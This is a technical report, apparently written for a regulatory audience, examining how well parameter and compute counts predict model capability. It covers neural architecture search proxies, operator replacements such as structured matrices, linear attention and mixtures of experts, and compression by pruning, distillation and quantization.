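Researchers designed zero-cost proxies to improve on plain counting. Most proxies pass one small batch of data through an untrained network and calculate a statistic. SNIP, for example, multiplies each parameter by its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that parameter, and adds up the absolute values. Zen-score measures how strongly the network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Each calculation takes a fraction of a second, compared with hours for training.

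The early proxies mostly failed to rank designs better than the two counts. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) compared them on several benchmarks and found that no proxy had a consistently higher correlation with accuracy. Choosing the NAS-Bench-201 design with the highest value on either count gave 71.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while choosing by each of eight proxies gave between 60.0% and 68.9%. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) reports a similar result for 100 designs from another search space, FBNet, where FLOPs had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy and no proxy exceeded 0.51.

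Li and colleagues think parameter count ranks designs well because it reflects several useful properties at once, whereas most proxies measure only one. A network with more parameters can represent more complicated functions. The benchmark networks also have similar depths, so those with more parameters tend to be wider, and wider networks are easier to train.

Newer proxies rank designs better than the counts do on NAS-Bench-201. Yang and colleagues compared 19 earlier methods, rerunning most of them under a single protocol, and several had correlations near 0.9. Beating parameter count in every kind of space is a harder test. The table gives Spearman correlations for the counts, ZiCo (a single proxy based on gradient stability) and AZ-NAS (which combines four scores).

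| Space | What varies | Parameters | FLOPs | ZiCo | AZ-NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | operators | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.790 | 0.897 |
| NAS-Bench-101 | operators and wiring | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.621 | 0.676 |
| TransNAS-Bench-101 | operators, on three tasks | 0.510 | 0.522 | 0.568 | 0.608 |
| NATS-Bench size space | layer widths | 0.824 | 0.512 | 0.841 | 0.756 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no single proxy robustly beats the counts across these spaces, although in their own figures ZiCo beats both counts in all four. ZiCo's lead over parameter count in the size space is only 0.017, about twice the variation they report between runs, and the TransNAS comparison mixes their own measurements with figures from an older source. Their conclusion is therefore defensible, but ZiCo is probably a slightly better guide than parameter count.

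But a better correlation didn't lead to better choices. Yang and colleagues also had each method choose one network from 3,000 on CIFAR-100, and averaged the results over five runs. ZiCo and parameter count both chose networks with an average accuracy of 70.73%. AZ-NAS, which had a correlation of 0.90 on that task, chose networks averaging 69.99%. The best available networks averaged 73.37%.

### Why the counts fail among the best designs

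To find the reason, Li and colleagues repeated their comparison with only the most accurate 5% of designs, about 780 networks on NAS-Bench-201. The correlations fell sharply for both counts and for nearly every proxy. The main exception was Zen-score on NAS-Bench-201. The correlations of both counts also dropped as they tightened the accuracy cutoff step by step. The same happened in the size space and on tasks other than classification, such as labeling every pixel of an image. Several proxies did better than the counts in some of these restricted comparisons.

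Parameter and FLOP counts are good at separating poor networks from decent ones, but much worse at separating good networks from the best. On NAS-Bench-201, the design with the most parameters scored 71.1% on CIFAR-100, while the best scored 73.5%. On ImageNet16-120, a harder set of images, the figures were 41.4% and 47.3%. The best design has no more parameters than the largest one, so the parameter count doesn't reflect its lead of 2.4 or 5.9 points.

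Part of the fall in correlation is a statistical effect called range restriction. Consider eight made-up networks whose accuracy generally rises with size, while differences in design move each result up or down a little:

| Parameters (millions) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% | 55% | 66% | 64% | 72% | 70% | 73% | 71% |

The Spearman correlation between size and accuracy is 0.83 across all eight designs but 0 among the four most accurate. Accuracy varies by 18 points across the full set, mostly because of size, so differences of two or three points due to design hardly change the order. The top four are within 3 points of each other, so design differences that large determine their order.

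If a count and accuracy followed a bell-shaped joint distribution with a correlation of 0.73, the correlation among the most accurate 5% of designs would be only about 0.37. Some of the drop that Li and colleagues found would therefore occur even if size had the same effect on good designs as on bad ones. A stronger correlation would fall less, from 0.95 to about 0.75 by the same calculation.

Parameter and FLOP counts rank designs less reliably when accuracy saturates. In NAS-Bench-Macro, both counts vary widely, but Su and colleagues found that many of the accuracies are close together. They suggest that extra capacity stops helping much once a network is large enough for the task. Beyond that point, size makes almost no difference to accuracy, and chance variation between training runs can change the ranking.

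*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* suggests that measures that cover only the top of the ranking may suit a search better, such as the share of the designs a proxy ranks highest that are among the best. An overall correlation gives as much weight to ordering the poor designs as to ordering the good ones.

Training designs briefly reveals far more about which are best than a parameter or compute count does. Yang and colleagues trained 1,000 of the NAS-Bench-201 designs for 30 epochs each and used the results to correct a ranking based on proxies. The networks they chose this way averaged 73.32% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost equal to the best available. This took the equivalent of 150 full training runs, about 1% of the training needed to test every design. Predictors that learn from fully trained designs also do well. White, Zela and colleagues found that a predictor based on decision trees reached a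 Kendall correlation of 0.73 on CIFAR-10 after about 55 designs' worth of training time. Yang and colleagues measured 0.58 for parameter count.

### What carries over to large models

These benchmarks consist mostly of tiny image networks. The best one in NAS-Bench-Macro has 2 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as a small modern language model. Li and colleagues also tested 200 convolutional networks and 100 vision transformers on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and the counts again had higher correlations than the proxies. This makes the counts' advantage less likely to be a quirk of small benchmarks, although these networks were still far smaller than large language models.

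The few tests on other kinds of network gave mixed results. For 200 small vision transformers, Yang and colleagues found that parameter count was the best single guide on average, but its correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.86 over seven tasks. The accuracies of these designs spanned only about 2 points, and this narrow range may explain some of the low correlations. On a space of small recurrent language networks, the best proxy they tried had a correlation of only 0.31, compared with about 0.92 for the loss after eight epochs of training.

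*LPZero* (2024) tested 14 proxies on 500 language transformers from FlexiBERT, a space of models related to the early language model BERT. Most of the proxies failed to beat parameter count. The paper's own proxy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 on these designs and 0.98 on 200 variants of GPT-2, so the same proxy can look adequate or nearly perfect depending on which designs it is tested on.

The benchmarks record forward-pass FLOPs rather than training compute. Within a single benchmark, both give the same ranking because every network trains on the same images for the same number of epochs. For the same reason, the benchmarks don't measure the effect of training longer, so their correlations are a poor guide to language models, which differ in both size and amount of training data.

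The dependence on range should carry over from image networks to language models, because it follows from how correlations work. Li and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 for both counts among ResNets and Wide ResNets, two families that use much the same design at different depths and widths. A developer's series of small, medium and large language models resembles such a family. Models of similar size from developers who use different methods are more like the top designs in a search space, where design determines the ranking.

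Regulators who compare only models near the frontier may have the same problem, though none of these studies tested this. Regulators would select models by compute instead of accuracy, but under the bell-shaped distribution described above, keeping the largest 5% weakens the correlation as much as keeping the most accurate 5%. The size of the effect depends on how widely frontier models differ in compute. If they are within a factor of two or three, the search benchmarks suggest that differences in design could easily make a model with less compute more capable than one with more.

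## Replacing operators in models trained from scratch

A language model does most of its computing with two operators. Dense matrix multiplication transforms the numbers that represent a single token, and attention moves information between tokens. Developers can replace either one before training. Researchers test a replacement by training the old and new designs with equal compute and comparing their losses. In language models, most replacements have reduced loss by less than doubling the compute would, and mixtures of experts are the main exception. Several replacements also make parameter and compute counts misleading, because they break the relationship between parameters and operations that the formula 6PD relies on.

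A more general formula shows where that link can break. If a forward pass takes F operations per token and the backward pass takes twice as many, training on D tokens takes

C ≈ 3FD

The formula 6PD is the special case where F = 2P. It fails when a model uses a parameter several times per token, skips some parameters, or does arithmetic that involves no parameters.

### Structured matrices in place of dense ones

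A dense layer of width d maps d inputs to d outputs, with a separate parameter for each input-output pair. It therefore has d² parameters and performs d² multiplications per token. A structured matrix follows a fixed pattern that reduces the number of parameters or operations.

A low-rank matrix squeezes the d inputs through a smaller set of numbers. A Kronecker product arranges the inputs in a square grid, then applies one small matrix to every row and another to every column. A Block Tensor-Train (BTT) matrix, in its simplest form, uses the same grid but has a different small matrix for each row and each column. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2024), in *Compute Better Spent*, give formulas for all of these. At a width of 4,096 they work out as follows, where the rank is the number of independent outputs a layer can produce:

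| Structure | Parameters | Multiplications per token | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| Low-rank, through 64 numbers | 524,288 | 524,288 | 64 |
| Kronecker product | 8,192 | 524,288 | 4,096 |
| Simplest BTT | 524,288 | 524,288 | 4,096 |

All three structured matrices need 1/32 as many operations as the dense layer, and a developer can use the saved compute for a wider layer. The formula 6PD accurately estimates training compute for the low-rank and BTT matrices, which use each parameter once per token. The Kronecker product uses each parameter 64 times per token, so 6PD gives only 1/64 of its training compute.

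Researchers had mostly studied such structures one at a time. *Searching for Efficient Linear Layers over a Continuous Space of Structured Matrices* (Potapczynski, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) put them into a single search space containing every operator that an Einstein summation can express. An Einstein summation multiplies arrays of numbers and adds up the products along the axes they share. A layer built this way arranges its input as an array with up to three axes and combines it with two arrays of parameters, A and B. An axis can be one of seven kinds, depending on which of the input, the output, A and B share it. Seven numbers between 0 and 1 describe each operator by setting how fast the length of each axis grows with d. The familiar structures are single points in this continuous space, and many other points are new operators.

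Two properties turned out to explain most of the differences in performance. The first is parameter sharing, ω, defined by

parameters / operations ∝ d^(−ω)

A dense matrix has ω = 0. (One passage of the paper gives 1, which contradicts this definition and is probably a slip.) The Kronecker product has 2d parameters and 2d^1.5 multiplications, so its ω is 1/2. The other property, ψ, describes how the rank grows:

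rank ∝ d^ψ

A full-rank matrix has ψ = 1, while a low-rank matrix that squeezes its inputs through √d numbers has ψ = 1/2.

Potapczynski and colleagues replaced nearly all the dense layers in small GPT-2 models, with 120,000 to 76 million parameters, with other operators and compared losses at equal training compute. The more an operator shared parameters, the worse it did. Among operators without sharing, those with lower rank did worse. Operators with full rank and no sharing all performed almost exactly like dense matrices, even though some needed far fewer operations for a layer of the same width. The pattern held for transformers trained to predict the pixels of small images and for simpler networks trained on artificial data.

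Dense matrices are good operators for reasons other than their density. This is reassuring for anyone relying on parameter and compute counts, because the structures that match dense layers' performance also use each parameter once per token, so the 6PD estimate of training compute still holds.

### Where the exponent improved

Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported a stronger result on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In both vision transformers and plain multilayer networks, training error fell as a steeper power of compute with BTT layers than with dense ones, so the advantage of BTT would grow with scale. Monarch matrices with four blocks, which are closely related to BTT, matched or outperformed dense layers, but their training error did not fall as a steeper power of compute.

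The experiments trained every model for the same number of steps, on the same photographs repeated hundreds of times with random alterations. They don't show what happens when a developer divides compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. On ImageNet, BTT matched a dense vision transformer with up to 3.8 times fewer operations, but this comparison at one level of performance doesn't measure the scaling exponent.

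The evidence for any gain on language is weak. Qiu and colleagues' GPT-2 model with BTT layers beat the dense one at equal compute, but most of the advantage came from the output layer, which turns the last layer's numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. When they excluded that layer's compute from the comparison, the two designs performed alike. The output layer takes a smaller share of the compute in larger models, so the gain would probably shrink as models grow. The later search, which trained models on text without repeating it and compared the best performance attainable at each level of compute, found no structure with a noticeably better scaling law than dense matrices.

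Comparisons of this kind can also make a replacement look worse than it is if researchers don't retune the training. Structured layers need higher learning rates than dense ones, by a factor that grows as √d for a Kronecker product. When Qiu and colleagues kept the dense model's learning rates, most of the structured networks soon stopped improving as they grew, and the benefit disappeared.

### BTT-MoE

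Since using fewer parameters per operation hurt performance, Potapczynski and colleagues tried more. That requires a mixture of experts, because a model can only have more parameters than multiplications if it leaves some parameters unused. In their design, BTT-MoE, every linear layer holds 8 or 16 full-rank BTT matrices. A small router picks two for each token and adds their outputs. A standard mixture of experts does this only in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, and leaves the attention matrices dense.

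With 16 experts, BTT-MoE reached the same loss as a dense model trained with 5.3 times as much compute. The corresponding gain for a standard mixture of experts was 4.1, so most of the improvement comes from using parameters sparsely, and the new structure adds a factor of only about 1.3. The structure still matters, because using dense or low-rank experts in every layer instead gave a gain of only about 2.

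These models were tiny and trained on 128-character passages in a reduced alphabet. Potapczynski and colleagues confirmed their main conclusions about matrix structure with a normal vocabulary and longer passages, but a gain of 5.3 at this size is poor evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

### What attention costs

In a text of T tokens, attention compares the average token with about T/2 earlier ones. Each comparison multiplies two lists of d numbers and adds the products, which takes 2d operations, so the comparisons take Td operations per token. Collecting information from the earlier tokens, weighted by the results, takes another Td. In each layer, attention therefore takes about 2Td operations per token, or 2T²d for the whole text. None of these operations uses a parameter, so 6PD omits them.

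Linear attention's running summary avoids this quadratic growth in compute. State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, and modern recurrent layers such as the xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM, keep similar summaries. Attention and its substitutes usually divide the d numbers among several parallel heads. If each head has width h, its summary can be a table of h × h numbers. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, count about four operations per entry to update the table and two to read it. With d/h heads, each layer therefore uses about 6dh operations per token, however long the text is. The summary takes less compute than attention once T exceeds 3h, or 384 tokens for heads of width 128.

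Take a transformer with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and heads of width 128. With the usual 12d² parameters per layer, it has 6.4 billion. Its forward pass takes the following number of operations per token, in billions:

| Context length | Operations with parameters | Attention | Linear attention instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 12.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 131,072 tokens | 12.9 | 34.4 | 0.1 |

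At the short length, replacing attention saves about 3% of the operations, and 6PD is nearly right for both designs. At the long length, replacing attention saves 73%. The transformer's true training compute is then 3.7 times what 6PD gives, while 6PD is still within 1% of the linear model's true compute.

The ratio of attention compute to the rest is 2Td / 24d², or T/(12d). The 6PD estimate therefore stays accurate for longer texts in wider models, which is why its error for Llama 3.1 405B was so small.

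6PD can even be wrong about which of two real models took more compute to train. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about a billion parameters, on 60 billion tokens in passages of about 8,000 tokens. The transformer took 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations and Mamba 3.6 × 10²⁰ by 6PD, but Bae and colleagues' full count was 4.5 × 10²⁰ for the transformer and 18% less, 3.7 × 10²⁰, for Mamba.

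### What happens to loss at equal compute

Bae and colleagues then gave every design the transformer's budget of 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so designs that needed fewer operations per token could train on more text. They tested two hybrids of attention and Mamba. One has two attention layers among eleven Mamba layers, and the other runs both operators side by side within two of its layers. They also tested a transformer in which most layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the previous few hundred tokens.

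| Design | Training tokens (billions) | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 60 | 2.750 | 52.0% |
| Mamba | 73 | 2.736 | 53.5% |
| Transformer, mostly sliding-window | 71 | 2.724 | 53.8% |
| Hybrid, separate layers | 73 | 2.716 | 54.0% |
| Hybrid, within layers | 72 | 2.709 | 54.9% |

Mamba's lead over the transformer comes entirely from the extra text. After 60 billion tokens, its loss was 2.758, slightly worse than the transformer's. A careful operation count would account for this kind of gain, because Mamba got more training for the same compute. Both hybrids had lower loss than the transformer even on the same 60 billion tokens and with 18% less compute, so extra text does not fully explain their lead.

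The best hybrid's loss is 0.041 lower than the full-attention transformer's. In these runs, 20% more text lowered the loss by about 0.02, and at that rate the transformer would need about 1.5 times as much text to catch up. The plain sliding-window transformer closes more than half of the gap, so much of the hybrids' gain over full attention doesn't require a new operator.

Average loss also hides a weakness of the fixed-size summary. When Bae and colleagues fine-tuned the equal-compute models on several tasks, Mamba did much worse than the transformer where the answer depended on details far back in the text, even though it had the lower loss. Mamba scored 13.1 to the transformer's 20.6 on summarizing government reports, and 36.5 to 51.9 on one set of trivia questions. The hybrids stayed within about a point of the transformer on both tasks, so a few attention layers are apparently enough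 to avoid the weakness. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* avoids relying on average loss alone by fitting separate scaling laws to ordinary loss and to performance on long documents.

### Whether attention replacements change the exponent

Beck and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 672 training runs of transformers and xLSTMs between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. They counted attention's operations in full. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget, across almost five orders of magnitude of compute, but its loss did not fall faster as compute grew. At 22 training tokens per parameter, the scaling exponent was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM. The transformer's exponent was also slightly higher at the four other ratios they compared.

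If that difference is real, the xLSTM's advantage shrinks by about a third for every thousandfold increase in compute. But the difference may just be noise, since Beck and colleagues give no error ranges for the exponents. These exponents aren't comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' 0.093 for the transformer, because Beck and colleagues fitted the whole loss without subtracting an irreducible part.

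When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, the best xLSTM had more parameters than the best transformer and trained on a similar number of tokens. The xLSTM uses less compute to move information between tokens, so the same budget can train a larger model, and the extra parameters appear to explain its lower loss. Plotted by parameter count, the best models of both families fell close to one line, so parameter count was a better guide across architectures here than compute was. The xLSTM's advantage also grew with context length, as the formulas for compute predict.

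Two things weaken the case for the xLSTM. Beck and colleagues compared it with a transformer that uses full attention in every layer, which Bae and colleagues' results suggest is a fairly weak baseline. They also measured only loss, so we can't tell whether the xLSTM shares Mamba's trouble with distant details. Three of the five authors work at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM code.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline and a more realistic model size. They started from Olmo 3 7B, an open model that already used sliding-window attention in three quarters of its layers. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, the linear-attention design that also appeared in the ASI-ARCH tests, and trained the resulting model on up to 6 trillion tokens. The parameter count rose only from 6.8 to 7.0 billion, and training speed was about the same.

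The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, which makes it about 1.5 times as token-efficient. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. Olmo 3's sliding windows had already removed most of the quadratic compute, so savings in attention compute can't explain much of this. The hybrid learned more from each token, which neither the parameter count nor the compute count reflects. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was ahead on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind on code and general question answering. After a further stage of training it was ahead in every group, but the two models were trained on somewhat different data in that stage.

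To test whether the gain would grow, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller versions of both designs, from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters, and fitted a Chinchilla-type formula to each. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22, the coefficient on training data was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a 12% difference. If everything else in the formula is equal, the transformer would therefore need (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as much data to match the hybrid.

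The gain seems constant rather than compounding, but the fits are uncertain. At 10²² operations, they predict that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The full-size run is better evidence that the gain is real, although it compares only one pair of models and the team changed a few training settings along with the operator.

Merrill and colleagues think hybrids learn more because they can represent more kinds of computation. Attention is good at retrieving an item from earlier in the text but bad at following a value through a long series of updates, while recurrent layers have the opposite strengths. They tested this with small models that had to predict the results of short programs. In the hardest task, the programs rearranged a set of pointers and then used one to look up a bit. The hybrid was nearly perfect, while the attention-only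 and recurrent-only models got worse as the programs grew longer.

One detail of this experiment shows that a capability can depend very little on parameter and compute counts. The team's version of Gated DeltaNet doubles one coefficient in the rule that updates the summary, which adds no parameters. Without the doubling, the hybrid was 57% accurate on programs with 128 updates, where guessing would score about 50%. The programs were artificial, and no effect this large has appeared on ordinary benchmarks.

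### Mixture of experts: total and active parameters

A mixture of experts makes the choice of P in 6PD matter a great deal. Bae and colleagues took the transformer from their comparison and replaced each feed-forward block with nine experts. One expert processes every token, and a router picks one of the other eight. The model has 3.79 billion parameters in total, but each token uses only 0.97 billion, exactly as many as in the dense model. Both versions trained on 60 billion tokens:

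- With active parameters, 6PD = 6 × 0.97 × 10⁹ × 60 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰.
- With total parameters, 6PD = 6 × 3.79 × 10⁹ × 60 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹.

The full operation count was 4.5 × 10²⁰ for both models. Attention accounts for 1.0 × 10²⁰ of that, and the estimate from active parameters covers the rest. The active parameter count is the right one for estimating compute because, for each token, an expert that the router doesn't pick performs no multiplications in the forward pass and needs no gradients in the backward pass. The total parameter count still determines how much memory the model needs.

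Neither active nor total parameters indicate capability well here. The mixture of experts had a loss of 2.656, compared with 2.750 for the dense model, and its average accuracy was 55.8%, up from 52.0%. The two models have the same active parameters and training compute, so those measures don't reflect the gain at all, while total parameters overstate it. Bae and colleagues' dense transformer with 350 million parameters had a loss of 2.882 after the same amount of text. If the trend from that model to the one with 0.97 billion parameters continued, a dense model would need roughly 2 billion parameters to match the mixture of experts, or a little more if returns diminish, which is about twice the mixture's active count and half its total.

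Gains from different replacements don't simply add up. Mixtures of experts lowered loss by 0.08 to 0.09 in all the designs Bae and colleagues tried. But adding experts to both the better hybrid and the transformer shrank the hybrid's advantage in loss from 0.022 to 0.008 on the same amount of text, though the hybrid still used 18% less compute. Multiplying published gains together may therefore overestimate what a developer could achieve by combining them.

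### Looped layers and lookup tables

A developer can also run the same layers several times in a row, which repeats the multiplications without adding parameters. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters runs all its layers four times for every token and trains on 100 billion tokens. The formula 6PD gives 6 × 10²⁰ operations, but the true figure is 2.4 × 10²¹ if the backward pass covers all four loops. To be accurate, the formula has to count each parameter as many times as the model uses it, both here and in convolutional networks.

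The matrix search is indirect evidence of how loops affect loss. Operators that used each parameter many times did worse at equal compute than operators that used each parameter once. If repeated layers behave similarly, a looped model should do worse than an ordinary model with the same training compute, though it may do better than one with the same number of parameters. The analogy is loose because a loop also makes the network deeper, while sharing parameters within a matrix doesn't.

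Lookup tables have the reverse effect. Every language model already has one, the embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model reads one row per token without multiplying anything. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per row, the table holds 524 million parameters, but Beck and colleagues count no operations for it. An output layer of the same size takes about a billion operations per token because it uses every parameter.

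A developer could add a much larger table as a memory for facts or common phrases. If a model with 1 billion ordinary parameters had a table of 10 billion more and read a few rows per token, 6PD would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 11. Such a table is an extreme mixture of experts, with very many tiny experts that do no arithmetic. The success of mixtures of experts makes it plausible that extra stored parameters would help, but a table only retrieves what it has stored, so a parameter in a table probably helps less than one in an expert.

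### Which count each replacement distorts

In the table, "too low" and "too high" compare 6PD with the operations that training really takes.

| Replacement | Parameter count | 6PD | Loss at equal training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank structured matrices without sharing | Changes in step with operations | Accurate | About equal on language |
| Structured matrices that share parameters | Understates operations | Too low | Higher |
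| Linear attention or state-space layers | Little distortion | Accurate, but too low for the attention they replace | Slightly lower, with poor recall in Mamba's case |
| Hybrids of attention and linear layers | Misses the gain | Slightly too low at long context | Lower |
| Mixture of experts | Total overstates capability, active understates it | Accurate with active, too high with total | Lower |
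| Looped layers | Understates operations | Too low, by up to the number of loops | Probably higher than without sharing |
| Large lookup tables | Overstates operations | Too high | Plausibly lower |

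## Compressing and rebuilding a trained model

Developers can also shrink a trained model. The smaller model keeps much of what the large one learned, but its parameter and compute counts leave out the large model's training. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nemotron-51B, Nvidia's compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, kept 98.4% of its parent's benchmark accuracy on average. Nemotron-51B trained on 45 billion tokens, while its parent had trained on 15 trillion. The formula 6PD gives about 1.4 × 10²² operations for Nemotron-51B and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the parent, roughly 450 times as many.

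The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 2.21 for a model with 51 billion parameters trained from scratch on 45 billion tokens. That is worse than the 2.04 it predicts for the Commission's Model A, which has only 3.8 billion parameters. Someone who knew only the child's parameter and token counts would not guess that it performs almost as well as a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Pruning

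Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that matter least, and developers usually train the rest a little further to repair the damage. The hard part is deciding what matters least. A feed-forward block, for example, turns each token's numbers into a longer list of intermediate values, called channels, and then combines the channels into an output. Each channel k adds its value X_k times a row of parameters W_k. Removing channel i therefore changes the output by exactly X_i W_i, and the size of the change is

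contribution of channel i = |X_i| × ‖W_i‖

where ‖W_i‖ is the length of the row. A channel with a typical value of 0.1 and a row of length 2 contributes 0.2, while one with a value of 3 and a row of length 0.5 contributes 1.5. Bercovich and colleagues average this over a sample of text and remove the channels that contribute least.

Removing whole channels, attention heads or layers leaves fewer or smaller matrices, which lowers both the parameter count and the operations per token. Developers can also set individual parameters to zero, which is called sparsity. The matrices then keep their shape, so the processor saves time only if it can skip the zeros. Regular patterns of zeros are easier to skip but restrict which parameters can be kept. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, trained a model with 100 million parameters, half of them zero. Its loss was 3.274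 when two of every four parameters had to be zero and 3.223 when 64 of every 128 did, which was as good as when the zeros could be anywhere.

Light pruning can leave accuracy almost unchanged. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a 56-billion-parameter model that Nvidia cut to 47 billion by pruning and distillation. Bercovich and colleagues report that the smaller version kept 99.94% of the accuracy on four tests. Cruder cuts reduce accuracy more. When they compressed the Llama model only by deleting attention or feed-forward blocks, its MMLU score fell from 81.7 to 75.4 before any repair training. Allowing a wider choice of replacements that use less compute gave 78.4, about half the loss.

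### Distillation

In ordinary training, the only target is the token that actually came next, such as "mat" in "the cat sat on the mat". In distillation, a trained model, the teacher, reads the same text, and the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities, perhaps 50% for "mat", 20% for "floor" and 10% for "sofa". The loss for each token is

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Minimizing this also minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree exactly. Each token now carries information about every plausible continuation, although researchers still disagree about why distillation works as well as it does.

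Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how much a student gains. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula of the form

L_S = L_T + g × (A / P^a + B / D^b)^c

Here L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on real text, and P and D are the student's parameters and training tokens. The factor g grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could achieve by ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T, so a large teacher trained briefly and a small one trained for longer are equally useful to the student if they have the same loss.

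Because g grows as L_T falls, a better teacher eventually produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The student can no longer imitate the teacher closely enough to benefit from its improvements. The formula predicts losses to within about 1%, but with the positive coefficients that Busbridge and colleagues specify, it always puts the student's loss above the teacher's. It therefore can't be exact for the runs in which their student did better than its teacher.

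The compute behind a student has three parts. If F_S and F_T are the operations per token for a forward pass of the student and the teacher, and D_T is the number of tokens the teacher trained on, the total is

C ≈ 3F_S D + F_T D + 3F_T D_T

The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to produce its probabilities, and to train the teacher. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter student trains on 100 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter teacher that was trained on 15 trillion. Using F = 2P, the terms are 6 × 10²⁰, 1.4 × 10²² and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even without the teacher's training, the student took over 20 times its own 6PD in compute.

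Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or will have another use. A student can then reach a lower loss than it would through ordinary training, up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. Beyond that budget, ordinary training does as well. If the budget must also cover training the teacher for a single student, the best distilled student always has a higher loss than a model of the same size trained ordinarily with the whole budget. Distillation therefore lets many students benefit from one teacher's training run, and leaving that run out of the compute count makes the gain seem to need no extra compute.

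These experiments used distillation in place of ordinary pretraining. A compressed model such as Nemotron-51B also starts with much of its parent's parameters, so it needs far less training. Bercovich and colleagues trained the assembled child on about 5 billion tokens with several loss functions, and the results show how much of the benefit comes from the parent's outputs rather than from more text. With ordinary next-token loss, the child's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 8.67 to 7.71. When it learned to match the parent's probabilities and internal values instead, the score rose to 8.87.

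### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Most developers use 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits, it takes 35 gigabytes. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the parameters have to be rounded. If the values are 0.1 apart, a parameter of 0.237 becomes 0.2.

Quantization changes neither a model's parameter count nor its number of operations, although processors can do low-precision operations faster. A quantized model usually performs somewhat worse than these counts suggest, but it costs much less to run. Distillation has the opposite effect on the counts' reliability, since a distilled model tends to perform better than its counts suggest.

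Developers can round the parameters after training or train the model to cope with rounding. The second method, quantization-aware training, uses rounded parameters in the forward pass while the training program adjusts a more precise copy. The trained model takes fewer resources to run, but training doesn't take less compute, because processors generally need both inputs to a multiplication at the same precision. To save training compute, developers must also round the activations, the values that pass between layers.

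Rounding after training is the easiest method, but it works worst on models that trained for a long time. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted the increase in loss as

δ = K × (D^x / P^y) × e^(−b/z)

where b is the number of bits and K, x, y and z are fitted constants. Since x and y are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as bits are removed. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so rounding destroys more of it.

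When a trained model is rounded to low enough precision, extra training eventually does more harm than good. So of two models with equal parameter counts, the one trained with more compute can be worse after rounding. Kumar and colleagues observed this in small models trained on up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter. The Commission's Model C has 60,000 tokens per parameter, so rounding could damage it badly, but this extrapolates beyond the range they tested.

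### Effective parameter counts

If rounding or sparsity makes a model behave like a smaller one, researchers can describe the result as an effective parameter count, the number of ordinary parameters that would give the same loss. Frantar and colleagues replace P in the scaling law with P × m, where the multiplier m depends only on the compression format. They trained each model in compressed form from the start and fitted these multipliers:

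| Format | Multiplier m | Parameter storage compared with 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit parameters | 0.923 | 1/4 |
| 2-bit parameters | 0.702 | 1/8 |
| 1-bit parameters | 0.466 | 1/16 |
| 8-bit parameters and activations | 0.857 | 1/2 |
| 4-bit parameters and activations | 0.747 | 1/4 |
| 2-bit parameters and activations | 0.289 | 1/8 |
| 1-bit parameters and activations | 0.067 | 1/16 |
| Half the parameters zero | 0.871 | 1/2, plus the positions of the zeros |
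| Three quarters zero | 0.622 | 1/4, plus the positions of the zeros |

A 10-billion-parameter model with 1-bit parameters should therefore have about the same loss as an ordinary model with 4.7 billion parameters, while using about a seventh of the memory. For sparse models, even the term "parameter count" can be ambiguous. If half of a model's 10 billion parameters are zero, its count is 10 billion when zeros are included and 5 billion when they are not, while its effective count is 8.7 billion.

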